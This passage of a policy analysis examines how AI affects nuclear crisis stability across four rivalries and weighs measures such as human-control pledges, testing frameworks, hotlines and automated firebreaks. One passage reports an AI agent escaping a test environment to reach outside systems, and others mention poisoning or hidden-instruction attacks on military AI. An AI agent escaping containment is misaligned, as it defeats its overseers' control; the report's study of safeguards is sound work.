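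A secure state may use conventional AI more freely because it has less to fear from retaliation, and this puts pressure on its opponent. In the example above, suppose a rival's new tracking software lowers a leader's estimate of survival from 95 to 80 percent. Automation would then look worthwhile to the leader, although the leader's own software is no more reliable than before. A state with a cautious nuclear policy can therefore push its rival towards a reckless one through its conventional programme.

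Hype about the tracking software could lower the leader's estimate just as much, even if the software did not work. The problem is worse because a frightened government could respond by automating part of its launch procedure much sooner than it could build new submarines, which takes many years. The automated procedure might remain even if the fear later proved unfounded.

### Four rivalries compared

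The warhead figures below are estimates by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 and exclude retired weapons.

| | United States and Russia | United States and China | India and Pakistan | North Korea against the United States and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 and 4,400 | 3,700 and 620 | 190 and 170 | About 60, against 3,700 American |
| Survivability | High on both sides | High for the United States, improving for China | Moderate; only India has begun submarine patrols | Low; depends on mobile launchers and tunnels |
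| Alert | Both can launch within minutes | The United States can; China stores most warheads separately | Both store most or all warheads separately | Unclear |
| First use | Both allow it | The United States allows it, China rules it out | Pakistan allows it, India rules it out | North Korea and the United States allow it |
| Who authorises use | The US president alone; Putin with one of two officials | The US president; China's Central Military Commission | Bodies headed by each prime minister | Kim Jong Un; the US president |
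| Missile flight time | About 30 minutes | About 30 minutes | About 6 minutes between the capitals | About 3 minutes from Pyongyang to Seoul |
| Shared systems | Bombers, satellites, most Russian short-range launchers | DF-26 missiles, satellites, probably regional command posts | Fighters, missiles and air bases | Short- and medium-range launchers |

The two shortest flight times come from the formula for a simple ballistic arc, t = √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Islamabad is about 690 km from New Delhi, and Pyongyang is about 195 km from Seoul. Engine burn time adds a little to the flight time, and a flatter path can shorten it.

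### The United States and Russia

Their large arsenals protect the United States and Russia from a disarming attack. If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, about 90 would survive. Better tracking software would have to work almost perfectly to change that. But these two states own nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, so a false alarm could do more damage between them than in any other rivalry.

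The two governments also know less about each other than they used to. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped sharing the required data years earlier. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. Arming bombers would take hours or days, submarines months, and land-based missiles several years. Russia says it will stay within the old limits for now. Analysts have less official data to check this against, so they now rely more on satellite images and the software that interprets them.

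In November 2024 Russia revised its published nuclear doctrine, which names five conditions that could lead to nuclear use:

- reliable data show that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies;
- an enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad;
- an enemy damages critical state or military sites in a way that would disrupt nuclear retaliation;
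- a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity;
- reliable data show a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross Russia's border.

Under the stricter 2020 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine, a conventional attack had to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy to justify a nuclear response. Wan says the new doctrine also covers aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one, which is how Russia sees Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the armed forces have changed their actual plans. Ukraine has sent large waves of drones into Russia since the change, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons, so its leaders clearly don't treat the listed conditions as automatic triggers.

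AI is most relevant to the two conditions that depend on "reliable data". Cheap drones make the condition about mass launches especially hard to apply, because software would have to distinguish a conventional raid from the start of a larger attack, and the doctrine doesn't say how many launches count as "massive". Operation Spider Web would not have met this condition, because its drones took off inside Russia. It came closer to meeting the condition about damage to Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

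In Russia, either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must sign Putin's order before a launch. This gives Russia a second person who could question a false alarm, whereas the American procedure does not require anyone to approve the president's order. The safeguard is weaker if both people are looking at the same software's output.

Russian strategists also mean something different by deterrence. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, explains that the Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". Western deterrence relies mostly on threatening to respond to an attack. The Russian version includes acting early to hold an opponent back, through a mix of diplomacy, information operations, conventional force and nuclear signals. Russia also deliberately keeps its thresholds vague. A Western analyst, or a model trained on Western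 assumptions, may therefore mistake an attempt to restrain NATO for preparation for an attack.

The formula used earlier for attacks on radars shows how large the error could be. Suppose that the chance of a Russian nuclear attack is 1 percent and that Russia would disperse its bombers before 90 percent of such attacks. If the model assumes that Russia would otherwise disperse them in only 5 percent of crises, a dispersal raises the estimate to about 15 percent. If the true figure is 50 percent, the correct estimate is below 2 percent. In 2025 Russia did spread many of its bombers across other bases, and Ukrainian drone attacks gave it an obvious reason to do so. A model that treated dispersal as a strong sign of nuclear attack would have overestimated the risk for months.

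Zatsepina thinks AI will probably make such misunderstandings worse. She also describes "reflexive control", the Russian practice of shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. If the opponent relies on an AI model, Russia can target the model too. But her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Western analysts also misread Russia without AI, and a model trained on Russian doctrine and past behaviour might correct their mistakes.

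Warning of an attack matters most in the rivalry between Russia and NATO, because both arsenals are hard to destroy and quick to fire. AI is most likely to stabilize a crisis if both sides use it to reject false alarms while keeping their sensors separate. Russia probably has more to gain from this, since its satellites long had large gaps in coverage and it would be weaker than NATO in a conventional war. NATO's targeting software is more likely to destabilize a crisis, especially if it helps attack Russian radars and command posts.

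### The United States and China

China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in 2025. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon says it has put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Perry World House writes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

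One explanation is that China fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. American missile defences and conventional weapons have improved, and a small arsenal leaves little margin for losses. Beijing's arms-control white paper of November 2025 supports this explanation, because it lists early warning, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities China wants. The Pentagon has suggested that China wants more ways to coerce its opponents during a conventional conflict, for example over Taiwan. Others think Chinese leaders mainly want the status of a great power.

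Kristensen and Korda do not think China has put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields, although it has had the technology for decades. A state planning a first strike would want multiple warheads, because one missile could then destroy several enemy silos. This assessment fits the defensive explanation better but doesn't prove it. Whatever China intended, an arsenal that can survive an American attack also makes it safer for China to fight a conventional war.

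China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in two white papers in 2025. For decades it also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which made the promise more believable because a false alarm could not have led to a quick launch. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 warheads, about 5 percent of the stockpile, are now deployed, but they consider this figure very uncertain.

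China is also building the means to launch on warning. According to the Pentagon, its satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The ability to launch on warning would make an American disarming strike less attractive and reduce China's fear of one. But if China launches after an alarm, it keeps its no-first-use promise only if the alarm is real. China has less experience of false alarms than the United States or Russia, whose officers learned from several frightening ones.

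Some Chinese experts think AI could make nuclear relations more stable. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other. It also suggested that stronger silos could offset the threat from AI. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make warning more reliable. Other Chinese experts fear that AI will weaken deterrence and encourage arms racing. The optimists have a good case on warning and hiding, where China is the weaker side. Their case is less convincing for U.S. reconnaissance, because knowing where China's launchers are also helps the United States destroy them.

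China's command structure would make a conventional war especially dangerous. A study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited by Saalman, found that nuclear orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, straight to the launch units. But regional joint command posts are expected to collect and analyse early-warning data. American planners would want to destroy those posts in a war over Taiwan because the posts also direct conventional forces. China's leaders could then find it harder to check whether a nuclear launch was needed, even though their chain of command for ordering one remained intact.

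Between the United States and China, attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces matter most, and the hunt for China's mobile missiles makes these attacks more alarming. Chinese AI is more likely to stabilize a crisis if it improves warning or helps launchers hide. American AI that finds targets could also help before a war by making an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless. Once fighting starts, it becomes dangerous if commanders use it against the Chinese mainland.

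### India and Pakistan

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it described as terrorist bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones.

Indian conventional strikes hit air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. One target, Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Indian planners had an ordinary military reason to attack an air base, but a Pakistani officer could also have seen the strike as a demonstration that India could attack Pakistan's nuclear command.

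President Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India insists that senior officers of the two armies agreed it directly. The governments also dispute how many aircraft each side lost. The Indian air force denied social media claims that India had struck a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. Reports that Pakistan had called a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, led some people to suspect a nuclear signal. Pakistan's defence minister said no such meeting had taken place.

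AI-made disinformation added to the confusion. Wan describes how mainstream broadcasters on both sides repeated fabricated images and reports of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, said the military had spent 15 percent of its time countering fake news. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have led to a longer war and possibly a nuclear confrontation.

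This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a fake changed a military decision. Governments can check some rumours quickly. Pakistani officers, for example, would have known within minutes whether a bomb had hit Kirana Hills. A false report that the other side was loading nuclear warheads would be more dangerous, because the government receiving it could not inspect the enemy's bases. Public anger over a fake could also make it harder for leaders to stop fighting, even if they knew it was false.

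Kristensen and Korda write that India and Pakistan both took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. This is evidence of restraint under conditions that many theorists would have expected to be very dangerous. But the war lasted only four days and neither army faced collapse, so it did not test what Pakistan would do if Indian tanks were approaching Lahore.

India has had a no-first-use policy since 2003. According to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, a political council led by the prime minister authorises nuclear use. Pakistan has not promised to refrain from first use and says its forces should counter the "full-spectrum" of threats, including a conventional invasion. Its warheads are probably all in storage, and it has no missile submarines. Missiles would take about six minutes to fly between the two countries, so neither could go through anything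 like the American warning procedure. Both therefore depend on arsenals that can survive an attack. Moving warheads out of storage in a crisis would protect them but might look like preparation to fire.

India also has to plan for China. South Asian Voices (2026), a website on the region's security, argues that India's changing nuclear posture is mainly a response to Chinese advances but inevitably alarms Pakistan. American tracking technology could therefore affect Pakistan indirectly. If it encourages China to build more missiles, India may respond with longer-range weapons and better surveillance, which would give Pakistan more to fear.

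Saalman found that India's official statements on military AI mostly concern drones and conventional tasks such as stopping border incursions. She also found signs that India uses AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles, a use far removed from a decision to launch. Horowitz expects Pakistan to be among the states more tempted by automation, but he offers no evidence that it has automated anything dangerous.

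The conventional balance matters most between India and Pakistan, since Pakistan's nuclear policy is largely a response to India's larger army. AI that helps Pakistan defend its territory or protect its bases would probably make a crisis more stable, because it would give Pakistani leaders more time before they had to choose between defeat and nuclear use. But a more secure Pakistan might worry less about Indian retaliation for attacks by militants. Indian AI is more likely to destabilize a crisis if it makes quick strikes deep inside Pakistan look safe. Tools that detect fakes would help both countries.

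### North Korea, South Korea and the United States

North Korea probably has about 60 warheads and enough nuclear material for at least 90. It has no prospect of matching the United States, and its leaders have particular reason to fear "decapitation", an attack that kills them before they can order retaliation. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons. Another part of its strategy, called Kill Chain, is to destroy the North's missiles before they can be launched.

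A law North Korea passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. It allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or nuclear command, even a conventional one, has begun or appears imminent. If an attack endangers the command system, North Korean forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. Wan notes that the law also permits nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states that act "in collusion" with a nuclear power, which clearly includes South Korea.

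"Automatically" may refer to a standing order to officers who lose contact with Kim, a form of pre-delegation, rather than to a computer. Either way, the clause looks easier to trigger than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required nuclear explosions as well as a loss of communications. Suppose that conventional bombing had a 30 percent chance of cutting Kim's communications and a 1 percent chance of coinciding with a nuclear explosion. A rule that required only the loss of communications would be met 30 percent of the time, compared with at most 1 percent for a rule that required both.

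The law may still make war less likely, because an American or South Korean leader who takes it seriously has less reason to try to kill Kim. It becomes dangerous once a war has begun, because headquarters, radio links and bunkers are normal targets in a conventional campaign, and targeting software may rank them highly.

North Korea fits Horowitz's thesis best because it has a small, vulnerable arsenal and a leader with good reason to distrust his generals. If Kim delegates launch authority, an officer might disobey him or fire too soon, but if he keeps it to himself, one successful strike might prevent retaliation. An automated system could seem to solve both problems, though there is no public evidence that North Korea has built one.

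On the Korean Peninsula, the hunt for North Korea's weapons and leaders affects nuclear stability most, and North Korea's rush to act before the hunt succeeds adds to the danger. AI on the weaker side could steady a crisis if it helped North Korea hide launchers or keep its communications working after an attack, but it would make the crisis more dangerous if it took over the decision to launch. On the stronger side, the main danger is tracking software. A North Korean missile could hit Seoul perhaps three minutes after launch, so if South Korean officers see a launcher leave a tunnel and a program predicts a launch with high confidence, they have a strong reason to fire first. North Korean officers know this, which gives them a reason to launch before the program finds them.

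## Measures that would reduce the danger

Governments can change how much depends on the three minutes of a missile's flight, even though they cannot lengthen the flight. The value of a measure depends on which part of the first-use condition it changes, whether a rival can verify it and what the state adopting it gives up. Governments have so far relied mainly on promises that humans will control nuclear use, which require states to give up little and are almost impossible to verify.

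### Promises of human control

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes the French and British wording, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a narrower promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.

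Russia joined neither statement. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on governing AI, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the text leaves out military uses.

A newer US-Chinese understanding also covers conventional war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If "major" refers to a whole campaign, AI could still choose each target within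 it.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover the leader's information? | Does it cover conventional war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Yes | No |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | No | No |
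| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems, including any AI in them | Yes | Only where systems are shared |
| United States and China, 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | Unclear | Yes, at least for "major" actions |

War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches. Under the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a president could still order a launch because software mistook a research rocket for an attack. A person probably approved the Minab school strike too, relying on outdated records.

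Promises about nuclear decisions also do not cover most conventional operations. The 2022 and 2024 promises would not have applied to Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers or India's strikes on Pakistani bases with nuclear missions, because neither involved a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Rivals cannot check whether a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions is being kept, because an officer who questions a forecast for two hours and one who approves it unread can produce the same signed order. Such promises are easy to make because few leaders want to hand over the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on politics and war. If so, the promises mostly forbid something that governments were not going to do. North Korea's law on "automatic" retaliation is one reason to doubt this.

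The promises would be more useful if detailed rules supported them. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) says that nuclear-armed states could jointly identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. Talks on this could cover conventional tracking software as well as launch systems.

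### The United Nations, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and US law

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

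Britain, France and the United States therefore voted against a principle much like their own. One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole command systems and asks governments to publish their policies. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected that this broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

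The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command does not bind states, but it put the subject on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

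The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reaches further, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to it. Its members review it every five years. Perry World House reports that the 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The conference therefore produced no shared commitment on AI.

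Section 1638 of the US defence law for fiscal year 2025 says AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section is a statement of policy about what happens after the president has decided, so software that gave the president misleading information beforehand could still comply with it.

### Steps a state can take alone

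A government does not need a rival's agreement to protect itself from its own false alarms.

| Step | What it changes | Can a rival check it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warning channels | Accuracy of q | No | Extra equipment and staff, slower confirmation |
| Testing and operator training | Accuracy of q | Only through published results | Skilled staff and later deployment |
| Separate nuclear networks | The state's own C and q | Partly, where satellites or antennas are visible | Money and fewer alternative routes |
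| Higher approval for nuclear-related targets | The rival's C and q | Only indirectly | Delayed or abandoned strikes |
| A posture that does not need prompt launch | Time to correct q | Partly, if warheads are stored separately | Possible loss of land-based missiles |

In an attack-warning system, at least one channel should run from a sensor to an officer without passing through the AI model that combines the other data. Otherwise, a second alarm may only repeat the first one's mistake. Engineers can test this separation during an exercise, on equipment disconnected from live operations, by feeding the model a simulated attack and checking that the separate channel shows nothing. A rival cannot inspect this arrangement but still benefits from it, because the rival would be the target of a mistaken launch.

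Separate networks can also limit the damage from AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The European Leadership Network cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The case shows why promises about a model's behaviour are not enough, although it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command. A physical one-way link that lets warning data out of the nuclear network, and nothing in, would still work if the agent misbehaved.

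Militaries could require a senior commander to review and approve each strike on a target that the screening described earlier flags as nuclear-related. This would not provide a check if the commander approved the whole list of flagged targets on the first day, and it would not stop a government that wants to hit an air base with a nuclear mission.

A rival can tell which of its radars are still standing without knowing the attacker's approval rule. On the figures used earlier, if a radar used only for nuclear warning survives several days of heavy bombing, the rival's estimate of the chance that a nuclear attack is coming should fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Sparing these radars can therefore reassure a rival without revealing anything about the attacker's software. It reassures less if the rival thinks the attacker missed the radar or plans to strike it later.

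Postures that do not need prompt launch would probably reduce the danger most, because they give leaders time to correct errors from any source. If officers exposed half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes (a rate invented for illustration), 38 percent of false alarms would still look real after the president's seven minutes, compared with about 1 in 4,000 after an hour.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends moving away from prompt retaliation and agreeing that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The United States could delay retaliation more easily than most nuclear-armed states because its submarines are secure. A sole-purpose policy would require Pakistan to give up its main way of countering India's larger army.

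Storing warheads away from missiles can lead to a race in a crisis, with each side hurrying to put them back before the other does. Separate storage is safest when the stored weapons can survive an attack, because then neither side has to win this race. A state could instead keep its missiles ready but drop its plans to launch on warning. That avoids the race, but a rival would have no way to confirm that the plans had been dropped.

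### The proposed risk-assessment framework

Testing matters more as AI spreads through the organisations that run nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He was referring to analysing large streams of data, which is far removed from launching missiles but closely related to the information a president would receive.

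*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a standard way to assess AI in American nuclear command and warhead maintenance. The rules would be stricter where a failure could cause escalation. A model that predicts how warheads age could leak secret designs, but it carries less operational risk than one that interprets warning data.

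The first test would measure how often a system presents false content as fact. Public benchmarks are not enough, because the system must be tested on the kind of data it would process in service, some of it highly classified. A second test would have the real operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they rely on it too much. A third test would have evaluators act as an enemy and try known attacks on AI, such as poisoned data or hidden instructions, while observing how the software and its operators respond.

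Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the military research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. The memo also recommends that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials settle trade-offs in the nuclear programme. This would bring AI risks into decisions about new equipment before the designs are fixed.

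The proposal is sensible, and the test with tired operators fills a gap because the aircraft experiments described earlier put nobody under that kind of strain. But the memo sets no pass mark, and a small trial can be falsely reassuring. Even if 100 operators all rejected a planted false warning, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

The Pentagon's AI office also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the technology it would be testing. An outside team with the power to block a system would be a stronger safeguard. The framework would also not cover Maven or other conventional targeting software, where much of the danger to shared systems arises. Test results would soon be out of date, because a new model can fail in new ways. The European Leadership Network recommends repeated "fail-safe reviews" to check whether safeguards still work, who is responsible and whether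 people can interrupt an automated process.

### Hotlines and notification

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an "incident", which could mean anything from a hacked chatbot to a drone firing on a ship. Officers will need to settle the definition beforehand, because they would have little time to debate it during an incident.

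Hotlines are inexpensive, and both sides can test them regularly to check that they work. The usefulness of a call depends on the message. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an approaching drone is part of an attack. A denial from the other side hardly changes that estimate, because an attacker would probably deny it too. A promise that the drone will turn back within ten minutes is more useful, because the leader can see whether it does. If the drone would turn back in 90 percent of innocent cases but only 10 percent of attacks, seeing it turn back lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but the example suggests that crisis staff should prepare messages the other side can verify for itself.

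Advance notice gives the same kind of reassurance. States already announce some missile tests and large exercises. European states, the United States and Canada also exchange military information and give notice of major military activities under the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War. The European Leadership Network proposes extending such notices to exercises with autonomous systems. It also suggests voluntary exchanges on how each country applies human control.

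A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people and software reading the sensors. Russia received one before Norway launched a rocket in 1995, but its radar operators still raised the alarm. Automated warning systems could check a list of announced launches before issuing an alert, but an enemy could then disguise an attack as an announced test. The software should therefore show the notice to an officer and leave the alarm on.

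### An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for rules on uncrewed ships and aircraft. It required crews to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to discuss violations. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build.

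A version for autonomous systems could set safe distances, require a signal showing that nobody is aboard, and require owners to answer quickly if a machine behaves strangely. It could also ban vessels from responding to a collision with force without a person's approval. Rivals could check the distances and signals without seeing any code, but would have trouble proving who or what had made a decision. The rules would mainly burden armed forces that use drones to watch or harass an opponent at close range.

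Such an agreement would reduce q by preventing some alarming encounters and making the rest easier to explain. But it has to include the states whose machines encounter each other. Johnson's fictional war starts with a collision between Taiwanese and Chinese vessels. China does not recognise Taiwan's government, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not connect Beijing with Taipei.

Wider rules on autonomous weapons are further off. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left it unclear whether those rules would be legally binding.

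### Limits on attacking warning and command systems

A promise not to attack early-warning satellites and radars or nuclear command links would directly affect C and q. It would also require a larger military sacrifice than the other agreements, because many of these systems also help an enemy fight a conventional war. For example, an American commander who had to spare every Chinese regional command post would leave China's conventional forces in the region under working command.

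A short list of protected systems would be easier to accept than a long one. Two rivals could start with satellites that warn of intercontinental missile launches and with radars that contribute little to conventional fighting. Each side would have to name the systems it wanted to protect, which would reveal some secrets, and would be tempted to add conventional command posts. A limit on the number of entries would force each side to choose which systems to include.

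A country would know if someone broke the promise by destroying one of its radars, although it might not know who had done it. Hidden code in a command network is much harder to detect. A US-Russian agreement also would not have bound Ukraine when it attacked Russian radars in 2024, but the United States could have cited the agreement when it informally pressed Kyiv to stop.

### Automated firebreaks

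A firebreak in a command system would be an automatic barrier that prevents AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on building such barriers. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up specific options. The partners plan to test them in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then with experts on other nuclear powers.

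One possible firebreak would let an AI agent read conventional intelligence but deny it any connection to systems that send nuclear orders. Another would prevent the conventional targeting system from assigning a weapon to a listed nuclear site until a senior commander had entered a separate code. A third would freeze the system after a set number of automated moves. In the earlier model, where 20 moves produced a 38-fold escalation, stopping after five would limit escalation to about 2.5-fold until people had reviewed the exchange.

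The freeze could be dangerous if it stopped a ship from shooting down incoming missiles, because an enemy could trigger it with a few harmless drones and then attack. It would therefore need to exempt defences against weapons already in flight, but it could still delay strikes on enemy territory. A firebreak can also fail if the list of nuclear sites is wrong or if a commander enters the code without thinking. However, engineers can test whether a firebreak works, which they cannot do with a promise of human control.

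### The main objections

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that works on risks from advanced technology, considers AI systems unpredictable, unreliable and unverifiable, and expects adversaries to have difficulty agreeing on a framework. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could show them one version of a program and install another after they leave. The best response is for states to agree on conduct that outsiders can observe, such as giving notice, keeping their distance and not attacking listed satellites. Perry World House adds that some AI standards and testing methods are public because of the technology's commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to those. This would help states agree on what to test, but it would not prove that a secret system had passed.

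States also have reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of how officers detect false warnings could help an enemy produce a convincing one. Resolution 80/23 accommodates this by asking states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". States can also discuss methods without describing their own systems. In the summer of 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Funding the centre commits none of them to any limits, but it shows that the United States and Russia will support some shared work on military AI even while voting against UN resolutions.

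Military planners have a stronger objection to measures that would take away an advantage in war. This objection applies to limits on targets and slower approval, but much less to hotlines, separate warning channels and tests. Planners might still accept some loss of advantage, since a conventional victory is worth little if it provokes a nuclear strike. The side that expects to lose the conventional war has less reason to agree, especially if it relies on the fear of escalation to deter an attack.

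States can also use agreements to conceal threatening activity. Russia gathered troops near Ukraine in early 2022, claiming they were there for exercises, and then invaded. A government could similarly publicize human control over its own nuclear weapons while using AI to locate its rival's weapons. States should therefore weigh notices made under these agreements alongside other evidence, and should not treat a rival's kept promise on launch decisions as evidence of restraint elsewhere.

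The last objection is that AI changes too quickly for agreements to remain useful. Perry World House replies that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces can absorb it. They have to change training, doctrine and routines before a new tool gives them much advantage, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that stay in flux for "years rather than months". Governments may still prefer not to commit themselves while they learn what the technology can do.

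The argument is convincing for nuclear command, where the United States relied on one family of warning satellites from 1970 until 2026. It is weaker for conventional war, where Maven's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that software can spread faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Negotiators can write rules about actions, such as which satellites are off limits and who must approve a strike, rather than about particular AI models, so that the rules would still apply after a software update. The rules would need revision if AI gave states unforeseen ways to weaken a nuclear force, so regular meetings like those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement would be as important as the original text.
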